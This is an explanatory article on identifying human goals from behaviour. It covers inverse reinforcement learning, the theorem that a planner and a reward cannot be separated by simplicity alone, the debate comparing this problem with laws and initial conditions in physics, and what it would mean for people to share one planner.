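# Identifying a shared human planner through invariance across people, tasks and contexts

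## Planners, rewards, and why one person's behaviour does not separate them

Identifying a shared human planner is a proposed method for inferring what people want from what they do. Any explanation of behaviour combines a person's goals with a planner, which is the way the person turns goals into actions, but an observer sees only the actions. An observer who is wrong about the goals can still predict every action correctly if a wrong account of the planner compensates for the error. The method is to watch many people, or the same people in many situations, and assume that the planner stays the same while the goals vary. Whatever stays constant across those cases would then belong to the planner. Most recent work on the problem comes from artificial intelligence, where designers want machines to learn human goals by observation because the goals are so hard to write down by hand. Economists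 have inferred preferences from choices since at least the 1940s.

### One choice and four explanations

Suppose Ana is at a kiosk with one doughnut and one apple left, and she has to take one of them. A *world model* describes the states she may face, the actions open to her, and what each action leads to, but not what is good. Here the only state is standing at the kiosk. A *policy* specifies what she does in each state. With one state and two actions, only two policies are possible, and Ana's is to take the doughnut. A *reward function*, or reward, gives each action in each state a number, and represents what she wants. Suppose only two rewards are possible. The doughnut reward gives +1 for the doughnut and −1 for the apple, and the apple reward reverses the signs.

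The *planner* is a function that takes a world model and a reward and returns a policy. It contains all of a person's rationality and all of their biases, where a *bias* is a systematic departure from the policy that would best serve the reward. Ana's world model never changes, so her planner reduces to a rule for what she takes under each of the two rewards, and there are four such rules.

| Planner | Under the doughnut reward | Under the apple reward | Rewards that fit Ana's choice |
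|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | doughnut | apple | doughnut reward |
| Minimiser | apple | doughnut | apple reward |
| Always doughnut | doughnut | doughnut | both |
| Always apple | apple | apple | none |

Four planners and two rewards make eight pairs, and four of the eight produce the doughnut. A pair that produces the observed policy is a *decomposition* of it. Most people would pick the maximiser with the doughnut reward, but the other three pairs fit the choice equally well. One is the minimiser with the apple reward, in which Ana wants the apple and reliably does the worst thing by her own lights. The other two combine a fixed habit of taking doughnuts with either reward. Each reward appears in two of the four decompositions, so an observer who started with equal odds on all eight pairs would still have even odds on what Ana wants. Watching her take the doughnut every day for a year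 would not help, since all four pairs already predict it.

### What the usual methods assume

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the branch of machine learning that infers a reward function from observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program instead starts with a reward function and learns, by trial and error, a policy that earns a lot of reward. Every inverse method needs an assumption about how the policy arises from the reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) calls this assumption a behavioural model. It is the same thing as a planner, and the researcher usually picks it in advance.

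People are too inconsistent for the simplest assumption, that they are optimal, so much of the field assumes instead that they are *Boltzmann-rational*. This means that they choose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so they choose better actions more often.

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)), summing over all actions a′

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and β sets how closely choice follows value. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows they get closer to always choosing the action with the highest Q. With β = 1 and the doughnut reward, Ana takes the doughnut about 88% of the time. Conversely, if she takes the doughnut on 88 of 100 visits, we can infer that the two Q values differ by about 2, but only if β is 1.

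In the right setting this works well. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application, in which researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate what travellers care about in a route. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Rawat and Rust also show that economists independently derived the same choice probabilities from different assumptions. In the economists' version, people always take their best option, and their choices only look random because the researcher cannot see part of the reward. In the machine-learning version, the agent gets a bonus for varying its actions, so the randomness is in how it chooses, which is much more like the planner than the reward. Because both versions give the same choice probabilities, no record of choices can distinguish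 them.

People's errors are often systematic, so they don't average out over enough data as random slips do. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that allows only for random error would infer that the person wants to smoke. Their model also allows for hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to take $100 now over $110 tomorrow while preferring $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. They applied it to a simulated walker who ended up at a doughnut shop on two trips out of three and at a vegetarian café on the other. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café and had given in to temptation, while a model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts. That probability is only slightly above even odds and depends on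 how likely the modeller assumed random error to be, but changing the planner was enough to reverse the inferred preference.

Treating biases as noise also ignores their direction. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Perhaps the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier. Under the noise assumption, there is no reason to prefer this explanation to the opposite one, that the student overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

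In the simulations of *Human irrationality* (2021), treating every agent as Boltzmann-rational harmed reward inference far more than irrationality did when the observer knew its type. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that a tiny error in the assumed planner can cause a huge error in the inferred reward if an adversary places it at exactly the observed actions. They also proved that, under a smoothness condition on how choices respond to the reward, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the planner. Skalse and Abate find that condition opaque and doubt that anyone has shown it to hold in ordinary cases. In their own analysis, they find that even a mild mistake about how steeply a person discounts the future can produce very large errors in the reward.

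A good fit to the data is weak evidence that the inferred reward is the person's own. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that any policy that gives every action some probability is noisily rational for some reward. A method that assumes noisy rationality will therefore always return a reward.

### The theorem of 2018

Assuming a planner is risky, but Mindermann and Armstrong showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (NeurIPS 2018) that it cannot be learned from the same behaviour as the reward without further assumptions. They suppose that the observer knows the environment and the person's entire policy perfectly, so further observation could add nothing. Because the environment never changes, they write the planner p as a function of the reward R alone. They prove that for every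 policy π and every reward R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. Nothing in the behaviour excludes such a planner, though it can look like a cheat. The probability of the policy given a reward is a sum over planners, P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p), which cannot be calculated without P(p), the probability of each planner, and P(p) cannot be obtained from the behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong regard this as an instance of Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone.

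A quantity is *identifiable* if enough data, together with the stated assumptions, determine it uniquely. Rewards were already known not to be fully identifiable. Adding a constant to a reward, or multiplying it by a positive number, does not change the best policy, and this ambiguity is harmless because the order of preferences stays the same. Other ambiguities disappear once the observer has watched an optimal agent in enough different environments. An unknown planner creates a more serious ambiguity, because any reward remains possible.

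The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had earlier described the difficulty without the theorem. In what he calls the "easy" goal inference problem, we have unlimited computing power and a lookup table of everything a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must extract a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano considers even this problem wide open. Making the model more accurate, the usual aim in machine learning, does not solve it, because a perfectly accurate model only imitates the person, mistakes included. A machine can do better than the person only if it can tell which parts of the behaviour were mistakes, so Christiano calls the model of mistakes "the main affair".

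### Degenerate pairs and what they cost

A *degenerate pair* is a decomposition that fits the behaviour perfectly and says nothing sensible about what the person wants. Mindermann and Armstrong build three of them, and the recipe works for any policy π:

- The indifferent planner with zero reward. The planner returns π regardless of the reward, and the reward is zero everywhere. Ana wants nothing and takes doughnuts anyway.
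- The greedy planner with the policy as reward. The reward is 1 for whatever action the person in fact takes and 0 for every other, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. On this account Ana wants to do exactly what she does and has never made a mistake in her life.
- The double negation of the greedy pair. The reward is −1 for the action the person takes and 0 for the rest, and the planner picks the lowest immediate reward. Ana now dislikes everything she does, and does it for that reason.

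The negation trick works for every planner-reward pair. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that flips the sign of the reward and then proceeds as p would. If p with R gives the observed policy, −p with −R gives it too, so even the most sensible account of a person has an alternative that fits the same behaviour but gives the person exactly opposite values.

Two opposite rewards can both be plausible explanations of the same action. An appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* describes Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house that only four tens can beat, Bob is betting very confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and think from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and think from his confidence that he will. The two rewards are exact negatives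 of each other for this hand, but both lead her to call. Examining Alice's reasoning might settle which is right, but only if the observer already knows what the symbols in her head refer to.

*Regret* measures how much the ambiguity can hurt the efforts of someone who wants to help. It is the best total reward anyone could expect to achieve, minus what the chosen policy achieves. Mindermann and Armstrong use a bound from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which is about machines that see their rewards through a possibly faulty signal. By this bound, whatever policy the helper follows, there is some reward for which its regret is at least half of the worst regret that any policy could suffer under any reward.

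The argument pairs each reward R with its negative, −R. Let V be what the helper's policy earns under R, and let M and m be the most and the least that any policy could earn under R. The helper's regret under R is M − V. Under −R every policy's total changes sign, so the best possible total is −m, the helper earns −V, and the regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m whatever the helper does, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. Choosing the R with the widest gap between M and m gives the bound.

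At the kiosk the gap is 2. A helper who buys Ana the wrong snack has a regret of 2. One who tosses a coin has an expected regret of 1 under either reward, which is the lowest that any helper can guarantee. This is a worst-case result that assumes every reward is still possible. A helper with some idea of what people like may do far better in practice, but must get that idea from something other than the behaviour.

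### Why the simplest explanation does not help

The main contribution of Mindermann and Armstrong's paper is an argument that preferring simple hypotheses is not enough to infer what a person wants from their behaviour. That preference is usually enough to avoid results like this, and "Ana likes doughnuts" does seem simpler than "Ana likes apples and always does the opposite of what she wants".

Their measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of an object. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses has high complexity because almost certainly no program much shorter than the record can produce it.

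Any pair that fits the behaviour produces the policy when its planner is applied to its reward, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. A program that produces the policy needs only a few extra lines to produce a degenerate pair. For the indifferent planner, these lines return the policy whatever the reward is and set the reward to zero. The degenerate pairs are therefore within a small constant of the minimum complexity. A pair and its negation also differ in complexity by at most a constant, because negating a pair only adds two minus signs.

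All of this depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the true pair has the one-character program "0" and every other pair needs an enormously long one. Mindermann and Armstrong exclude such cases by calling a language "reasonable" if the conversions in the proof add at most c to a program's length, for some c that seems intuitively low. They defend this by noting that the steps are short in ordinary languages (picking the best action takes little more than a loop), but they give no value for c. One NIPS reviewer of an earlier draft of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) worried that the constants might be large, but expected the central claim to hold. Critics have also asked whether the argument proves too much, since physics divides its data into laws and initial conditions in a similar way.

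The claim that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones remains a plausible conjecture. A full description of a sensible planner has to include the size of each bias. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. The description also has to settle what counts as a bias, and people disagree about that, sometimes with their own earlier answers. The result about negation does not depend on this conjecture. Even if the sensible pair were the simplest of all, its twin with the opposite reward would be longer by no more than those two minus signs.

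Other versions of simplicity do not solve the problem either. The paper's appendix considers penalising long running times, but the indifferent planner runs as quickly as the policy itself. Limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the greedy pair, and limiting only the reward's complexity still allows the zero reward. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but it allows mixtures that use one pair in some states and another in the rest.

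### Normative assumptions

People regularly work out what others want, and their judgements often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share some starting beliefs that go beyond a preference for simplicity and that they did not learn from observing behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about the reward or the planner that nobody can deduce from behaviour and that select one decomposition over others that fit equally well. Examples are "people are fairly good at getting what they want" and "in this task the person wants to win".

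It is less clear how many assumptions are needed. In the comments on Armstrong's informal version of the argument, one reader proposed that a few obvious cases would narrow the possible rewards considerably. Someone who picks up a kitchen knife and makes a sandwich evidently preferred that to stabbing themselves, and this judgement alone rules out many absurd rewards. Armstrong replied that ruling out particular rewards is easy, but that the space of rewards is vast, and adding enough examples to single out the right one amounts to writing it by hand. Neither had a worked-out list of assumptions to test, so the exchange shows the range of opinion but doesn't settle the question.

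The assumption that everyone has the same planner is a different kind of candidate, because it does not mention what anyone wants or how rational they are. It bears on the theorem's use of a single policy as data. A planner is a function over all possible rewards. One policy may cover every state a person will ever face, but it gives the planner's output for only one reward, and we cannot tell from the policy which reward that is. In Ana's case, the maximiser and the doughnut habit differ only in what she would take under the apple reward. If the doughnut reward is her real one, her behaviour will never show which planner she has, but the behaviour of a second person with the same planner and a liking for apples would.

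## The comparison with laws and initial conditions in physics

The reasoning behind the search for a constant planner is easiest to follow in a dispute about physics. In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo replied to Mindermann and Armstrong's claim that Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, cannot separate a person's planner from their reward. He said that their argument, if it worked, would work just as well against physicists who use the same preference to find the laws of nature. Armstrong answered, but the two did not reach agreement. Two readers who joined the discussion suggested why physicists succeed and what an observer of people would need to succeed in the same way.

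### Kokotajlo's objection

Physicists explain a sequence of events E using initial conditions C, which describe the starting state, and laws L, which map that state to everything that follows, so L(C) = E. This has the same form as p(R) = π, where the planner p corresponds to the laws, the reward R to the initial conditions, and the policy π to the events.

Physics then also has degenerate pairs of laws and initial conditions. In one, the initial conditions are an empty void and the law is "and then E happens". In the other, the initial conditions contain all of E and the laws do nothing. Both pairs fit every observation, and both are almost as short as the shortest description of E, since they can use that description as a component. By Mindermann and Armstrong's reasoning, a physicist who looked for the simplest pair would end up with one of these or something equally strange. Kokotajlo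 thought that few philosophers of science would accept this conclusion.

A physicist who adopted the void would give bad answers to counterfactual questions, which are about what would have happened if things had been different. Suppose someone asks whether any missiles would have flown if a government had posted its nuclear launch codes on the internet. The usual way to answer is to change the conditions, keep the laws and work out the consequences. But the void's law produces E from any conditions, so it implies that posting the codes would have changed nothing. The fixed habit of taking doughnuts has the same defect, because it predicts that Ana would take the doughnut even if she wanted the apple.

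Kokotajlo accepts Mindermann and Armstrong's proof that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as the policy π, but questions their support for the conjecture that the intended pair, the one people would recognise as right, is much more complex. The proof is compatible with Kokotajlo's *Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis*, that the intended pair is the simplest way to generate the policy. If so, every degenerate pair contains the intended pair, because a program that returns π whatever the reward still has to produce π, and the shortest way to do that would be to run the intended planner on the intended reward. A search through programs in order of length would then reach the intended pair shortly before the degenerate ones.

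Three arguments supported the conjecture, and Kokotajlo used a comparison with physics to attack it. The first was that a sensible account of human biases would be very complicated. It would, but behaviour that comes from a large and messy brain probably has no short description of any kind, and the question is only which description is shortest. The second was that the sensible pair contains more information than the policy. But any physical theory also contains more information than the history it explains. For example, a theory might include a clause that creates infinite energy in some rare interaction that never occurs, and we could not learn from the whole history of the universe whether the clause is there. Nobody concludes from this that the laws and initial conditions together must be more complex than the history. The third was that philosophers and economists have tried for years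 to write down the sensible pair and have not managed it, but physicists have not finished writing down the laws of physics either.

Kokotajlo did not believe the hypothesis, and claimed only that the paper had failed to exclude it. One of his doubts was that the simplest generator of a person's behaviour might have many components, with no obvious line between wants and methods. He also offered a test case in which a man says he cares about the poor, but gives little, gives it where others can see, and picks ineffective charities. The man may care, with a separate bias explaining each lapse, or he may want other people and himself to believe that he cares. Both explanations fit, but the second is much simpler. Anyone who thinks the first might still be true is admitting that simplicity is not enough to decide between them, but Kokotajlo was inclined to take the simpler explanation as evidence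 that the man doesn't care.

### Armstrong's answers

Armstrong's main answer concerned information about biases. A sensible pair specifies what the person does and how far each action falls short of what would serve the reward. Under such a pair, paying more for chocolate because of the digits in one's social security number is a bias, but paying more because the chocolate tastes better is not. The degenerate pairs contain almost no such information, since the bias is zero everywhere with the indifferent or greedy planner and −1 at every step with the negated greedy planner.

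Armstrong compared the pairs to two compressed files. One unpacks into a picture. The other unpacks into the same picture and a second, intricate one. Unless the second picture is easy to work out from the first, the file that holds both must be larger. With K for Kolmogorov complexity and b for the full list of biases, the argument is roughly this:

K(p, R) ≥ K(π, b) ≈ K(π) + K(b | π)

Ignoring small constants, a program that produces the sensible pair must be at least as long as the shortest program that produces both the policy and the biases, because the pair determines both. That length is the sum of two terms: the length of the shortest program for the policy, and the length of the shortest program that gets the biases from a shortest description of the policy. If the second term is large, the sensible pair is much more complex than the policy, and a preference for simplicity favors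 the degenerate pairs.

Kokotajlo replied that this assumes what it should prove. If the shortest program for the policy is the intended planner applied to the intended reward, anyone who has that program can read both parts off it and calculate the biases in a few more lines, so the last term is small. Armstrong accepted that this was possible, but he cited as evidence for his side that nobody has found a simple way to get the biases from the policy, and that no elementary manipulation of the policy yields anything suitable. This evidence is rather weak, because nobody has a complete human policy to manipulate and no general procedure exists for finding the shortest program that produces a given object.

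The dispute over the negated pair went differently, because −p with −R is about as simple as p with R whether or not the conjecture holds. Kokotajlo thought that this would discredit Occam's razor everywhere, since any theory has a twin in which two inversions cancel out. A search for the simplest theory would reject most such twins, because they add something pointless to the original. This argument is less convincing for negation, which undoes itself. The minimiser and the maximiser are each the other with a sign reversed, and a program that picks the worst action need not be longer than one that picks the best, so neither is plainly the original.

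Armstrong also argued that physics divides naturally, while people do not. Every physical theory he knew of had a clear boundary between laws and initial conditions. He thought that dividing a person into wants and rationality only feels simple because people have a theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and wishes to others, which is effortless to use but very hard to write as code. Kokotajlo agreed that physics is easier to divide but did not think this mattered, because the hypothesis is about how the intended pair compares with other ways of producing the same policy, not with physics. By then Armstrong doubted that the analogy was helping much, and neither of them had explained why physics divides so cleanly.

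### Why laws come apart from conditions

One commenter suggested that if we searched for any input and any dynamics that together reproduce the history of the world, and selected only for simplicity and fit, we probably could not use the resulting dynamics to answer counterfactual questions. If we could, the commenter would expect this to be because physics really does follow simple dynamics that are invariant to the input state. The same dynamics would apply whatever the starting state, so we could change that state and still trust them.

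Another commenter explained how an observer could find such a rule. The laws turn each state of the world into the next, rather than calculating E from C only once, so a single history contains many examples of their inputs and outputs. A policy is the output of just one application of the planner, and the input, the reward, is missing. The commenter concluded that to infer the planner and the reward correctly, we would have to see the same planner applied to other rewards, along with the resulting policies.

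Suppose someone drops a ball from a tower with no air resistance, and a camera records its height and speed every tenth of a second for two seconds. In each interval the ball gains about 0.98 metres per second of speed, and its height falls accordingly. One drop therefore gives twenty applications of one rule, from twenty different starting states. If we require a single rule that takes each state to the next, both of Kokotajlo's degenerate pairs fail. The law "and then E happens" would restart the whole drop at every step, and laws that do nothing would leave the ball hanging in the air. Both kinds of law make wrong predictions from the second step on, so their length no longer matters.

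| | Falling ball | Person |
|---|---|---|
| What stays constant | law | planner |
| Input | state at one moment | reward |
| Output | state at the next moment | policy |
| Applications in one record | one per time step | one |
| Can the observer see the input? | yes | no |

A general rule shortens a description only when there is enough repetition. A third reader gave the example of a list of factorials, 1, 2, 6, 24 and so on. Printing a short list takes less space than defining a factorial, but for a long list the definition is shorter. One policy is like a list with a single entry, which is too short for a general rule to save space.

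The abstract of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* points out that following the same person into new environments would not help. The reward itself has to vary, because a person wants the same things in each new environment, and a planner that ignores the reward can have a stored response for each one.

### The argument from invariance

Together the two comments suggest an argument:

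1. Physicists can separate laws from initial conditions because the laws stay the same across many different states.
2. People likewise apply one planner to many different rewards.
3. Enough behaviour, produced under enough different rewards, determines what stays the same, and what stays the same is the planner.
4. Once we know the planner, what remains to be explained in each person's behaviour is the reward.

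Neither commenter put the argument forward in this form, and the one who spoke of invariance would have rejected step 2. That commenter expected physics to have invariant dynamics but would have been "astonished" if people had a reward in their heads that they were trying to maximise. Without a reward, a planner has no input, so it can't be constant across inputs. A defender can answer that the argument needs only a description of people that works across many cases, whether or not the brain stores anything like a reward. Armstrong himself treated the division into planner and reward as a stance that an observer adopts. But then an observer of people has to assume the constancy that physicists find in nature, or check for it by other means.

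Step 3 is also harder to defend for people than for falling balls because the inputs are missing. Suppose an unknown function turns 1, 2 and 3 into 2, 4 and 6. Doubling is an obvious guess, and we could test it on a few more inputs. But suppose we see only the outputs 2, 4 and 6. The function might have doubled 1, 2 and 3, added one to 1, 3 and 5, or left 2, 4 and 6 unchanged. More outputs would not tell us which unless we knew something about the inputs. Observing many people gives us more outputs of the shared planner than observing one person could, but we still do not observe the reward that went into each one.

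Step 4 has a smaller gap. An observer who knows the planner can infer the reward only to the extent that different rewards lead to different behaviour. If Ana's planner were a fixed habit of taking doughnuts, an observer who knew this still could not tell from her behaviour what she wanted.

### Is constancy what marks a law?

Two works by the physicist Eugene Wigner support the first step well. In his 1963 Nobel lecture, *Events, Laws of Nature, and Invariance Principles*, he called the clear separation of laws from initial conditions the surprising discovery of Newton's age. He also argued that people could hardly have discovered the laws if the connections between events had changed from day to day and from place to place. In an earlier essay, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Natural Sciences* (1960), he explained that physics is possible because only a few of a vast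 number of conditions affect what happens. His example is Galileo's falling rocks, which land together if dropped at the same time from the same height, whatever the weather and whoever drops them.

A physical law is constant in two ways. It holds across starting states, so it covers a ball thrown upwards as well as a ball dropped. It also holds across places and times, so the same experiment gives the same result in Pisa and in Princeton. For people, the first kind of constancy corresponds to one planner that handles many rewards. The second corresponds to two people with the same reward behaving alike in the same situation. Physicists check the second kind by setting up the same conditions in another place. An observer of people cannot easily do this, because finding two people with the same reward already requires a way to tell what people want.

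Wigner's account does not make constancy a sufficient test of a law, and the history of physics shows why it isn't enough. Near the ground, every falling object gains about 9.8 metres per second of speed each second. This figure depends on the mass and size of the Earth, which belong to the initial conditions, and on the Moon it is about 1.6. But someone who had never left the Earth could easily mistake it for a law, because it looks the same in almost every place and at every time. Kepler likewise treated the spacing of the planets as a matter of law and tried to derive it from the five regular solids, but in Newton's theory the spacing depends on how the solar system happened to form. A want that every observed person has would be constant in the same way as the 9.8 figure, so step 3 would wrongly assign it to the planner.

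The philosopher James Woodward's stricter test, in *Making Things Happen* (2003), is whether a relationship would continue to hold under interventions. An intervention changes one quantity in such a way that any effect on a second comes only through the first. Barometer readings fall before storms in every town and season. But if someone forces the needle down by hand, no storm follows, and observing more towns would not reveal this.

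Most comparisons between people, like comparisons between towns, involve several differences at once. A surgeon and a professional gambler want different things, but they also differ in training, information and experience of risk, any of which might affect how they plan. If their behaviour differs, the observer cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the reward. An experimenter who pays volunteers to collect red tokens one day and blue tokens the next comes closer to intervening on the reward alone. This works only if the payment outweighs the volunteers' other wants and does not change how they plan, for instance by making them concentrate harder.

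For Woodward, invariance also comes in degrees. The force a spring exerts is proportional to how far it is stretched, but only up to a point, after which the spring deforms or breaks. The relationship is still useful to engineers who know its limits. This suggests a more modest and believable version of step 2, in which people share a planner for some range of decisions, such as everyday purchases, but not for decisions made in panic or in an unfamiliar field. The observer would then need to know where the range ends, or they could mistake a change of planner for a change in what people want.

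### Where the comparison breaks down

Physicists can often measure or choose initial conditions. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's argument, one reader pointed out that an experiment puts a counterfactual into practice, and that physicists can use the results to learn which facts belong to the laws. Another objected that an experiment shows only what happens in the actual world. The objection is fair, but it does little to weaken the method. Dropping a second ball from a greater height shows what the first ball would have done from there only if the same law governs both drops, and a long series of drops from chosen heights is a good way to test that assumption.

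When physicists cannot observe the conditions, they face nearly the same ambiguity as someone inferring rewards. In the 1840s, Uranus was departing from the path predicted by Newton's laws. Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws and changed the assumed conditions, calculating where an unseen planet would have to be to cause the departures. Astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within about one degree of that position in 1846. Le Verrier later proposed another unseen planet, closer to the Sun, to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit. Nobody could confirm it, and in 1915 Einstein explained the irregularity with a new theory of gravity. The orbits alone could not show that the assumed conditions were wrong for Uranus while the law was wrong for Mercury. Astronomers needed telescopes to establish that Neptune existed and the other proposed planet did not. No comparable instrument detects rewards.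 Brain measurements might help, but researchers would first have to establish which signals represent wanting something.

The second difference is in what the investigator needs to know. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a hypothetical rival to general relativity that makes exactly the same predictions. No evidence could change the odds between the two theories, but those odds have no practical importance because either theory would work equally well for making predictions. One of Kokotajlo's readers made a similar point about quantum mechanics. The randomness might arise at the moment of each event, come from hidden processes that only look random, or follow a sequence chosen before the universe began. Physicists can disagree about this and still calculate the same probabilities. At the kiosk, the maximiser who wants the doughnut and the minimiser who wants the apple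 also agree on every prediction. But the two pairs recommend opposite purchases, so a helper needs the odds between them to decide which snack to buy.

Kokotajlo objected that scientists want to answer counterfactual questions as well as make predictions, and that the division into laws and initial conditions matters for those questions. A reader replied that a good enough predictor could answer them without the division. We could show it a record of everything so far, followed by a video of someone posting the launch codes, and ask what comes next. That reply seems sound if the predictor has learned how the world responds to new situations. The same method would work for predicting what people would do, but it would not tell us what they wanted.

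Another reader noted that nobody has the whole of E. Physicists have only the events up to now, so a degenerate theory could fit them all and still mispredict later ones. That gives physicists a practical reason to prefer one theory over another, and over time it also gives them evidence, since they can reject the theories whose predictions fail. An observer who has the wrong reward may never get such evidence, because the maximiser and minimiser hypotheses also predict the same future behaviour.

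Unlike planets, people can talk about what they want, which seems to be an advantage in studying them. A commenter argued that Mindermann and Armstrong had proved the wrong theorem, because a decomposition ought to fit what people say about themselves as well as what they do. People say things like "if I were more rational, I would be exercising right now instead of watching TV", which is a statement about a reward and a bias. Armstrong replied that saying such a thing is itself an action, and that an observer needs some assumption before treating it as true. The kiosk example shows why that assumption matters. If Ana wants the apple and reliably does the worst thing for herself, she will say the doughnut when a helper asks which snack she would like.

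## What it means for two people to use the same planner

At the kiosk, Ana's planner could be a function of the reward alone because her situation never changed. For people in different situations, the planner also needs the situation as an input. Shah and colleagues write it as a function D of the world model w and the reward r:

π = D(w, r)

The policy π assigns a probability to each action in each state, so D can include random slips as well as systematic biases. People share a planner if a single D produces all of their policies, so that πᵢ = D(wᵢ, rᵢ) for every person i. If i stands for tasks instead of people, the same formula means that one person plans the same way in every task.

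The observer still has to decide whose world model w is. Suppose Ana and Ben both want coffee. Ana walks to the nearest café, but Ben wrongly believes it is closed and walks to another. If w describes the real street, the same inputs have led to different policies, so Ana and Ben have different planners. If w describes the street as each of them imagines it, they may well share a planner. Daniel Filan raised a similar point when he interviewed Rohin Shah for the podcast AXRP in 2020. He said that many cognitive biases seem to be wrong beliefs about the world rather than faults in planning. Shah replied that a planner could first turn the true world model into a false one and plan with that. This keeps the definition simple, but it puts people's mistaken beliefs into the planner, which makes it less plausible that everyone has the same one.

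Shah and colleagues also assume that all the world models have the same states and actions. This is true of mazes that differ only in where their walls are, but not of a maze and a poker game. Researchers would have to describe the maze and the poker game in common terms before they could ask whether a person plans the same way in both.

### The look-up table

The bigger problem is that any behaviour satisfies the definition. An observer who has recorded people's policies in a thousand situations can list the policy followed in each. This list is a single function from world models and rewards to policies, even though it ignores the rewards and its entries are unrelated. If Ana and Ben behave differently in the same situation, the observer can assign them different rewards and give each reward its own entry. The list fails only if two people have the same world model and reward but different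 policies, and an observer who cannot see rewards can always avoid this by assuming that the rewards differ.

Filan asked Shah what it meant for the planner to be "the same" in different environments. Shah answered, "I wouldn't be able to write down a formal meaning of this", and gave the example of a planner that returns one policy if a ball is on top of a vase and an unrelated policy otherwise, which is technically still one planner. He concluded that the assumption must be that people use a *simple* or *reasonable* planner in all the environments, and that some reliance on simplicity is unavoidable. He compared this to the problem of induction, the question of how we can know that the past is a good guide to the future when nothing we have observed rules out, for example, an invisible evil god who will turn off the sun tomorrow.

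The comparison with the factorials is fair as far as the list is concerned, because a rule is shorter than a list once there are enough entries. The simulated mazes of Shah and colleagues have 14 × 14 squares, with five possible actions in each. Listing a policy for one maze can take about 455 bits (binary digits), and every further maze needs as many again. With a real planner, we describe the planner once and then add only a reward for each maze. Seven squares in each maze carry a reward. Specifying which seven takes about 41 bits, plus a few more for the amounts. But simplicity still does not distinguish the maximiser from the minimiser.

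In the code, "the same planner" meant one neural network for all the mazes. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions, so using one network works as a rough preference for simple planners. This doesn't define "the same planner", because a different network might learn different planners more easily. People's planners may also not be simple. Shah and colleagues warn that people probably have different biases in different tasks, because they use rules of thumb specific to each task. Someone who plans largely by habit may have something quite like a list in their head, and an observer who insisted on a simple planner would misread them.

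### Same choices or same method

The definition compares planners by their outputs, so two people who reach the same choices by different reasoning count as having the same planner. A stricter definition would compare their methods, but computer scientists have trouble doing this even for short programs. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no precise rule can capture what people mean by "the same algorithm". One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. For 21 and 6, one version divides 21 by 6, gets a remainder of 3, and finds that 3 divides 6. Another version subtracts 6 from 21 until 3 is left, then subtracts 3 from 6. People can reasonably disagree about whether these are one algorithm or two.

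A later paper with the same main title, *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), points out that comparing outputs is too coarse for many purposes. By that test, a fast method for finding the shortest way to connect a set of points is identical to a search through every possible way. The paper proposes measuring a distance between programs instead of classifying them as the same or different.

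An observer who only wants to infer rewards can usually ignore differences in how people plan. Those differences matter when the conditions change. A fast method and an exhaustive search may produce the same choice after an hour but not after ten seconds, so two people who choose alike when they have plenty of time might choose differently under time pressure.

### Four claims about sameness

"They use the same planner" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them may not support the others.

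| Claim | What would violate it |
|---|---|
| One person uses the same planner in all their tasks | The person wants to do well in two tasks but makes opposite mistakes in them |
| Different people use the same planner | Two people with the same reward and world model behave differently |
| A person's planner is the same in every context | With the same wants and the same options, the person chooses differently when stressed or when the wording changes |
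| People use the same formula with personal settings | No setting of the formula fits some person's choices |

A violation is hard to confirm when the rewards are unknown. In *Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation*, people's answers about waiting for imaginary money and food did not predict how long they waited for videos and sweets in a foraging game. They might have planned differently in the two tasks, but the rewards also differed.

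Filan described a way to make rewards more alike between people by paying volunteers in lottery tickets. Twice as much money may not be twice as good, but two tickets give twice the chance of winning that one does. Each person's reward is then proportional to the number of tickets, so the rewards differ only in scale, which is harmless. However, this works only if people treat a doubled chance as twice as good, which is already an assumption about the planner.

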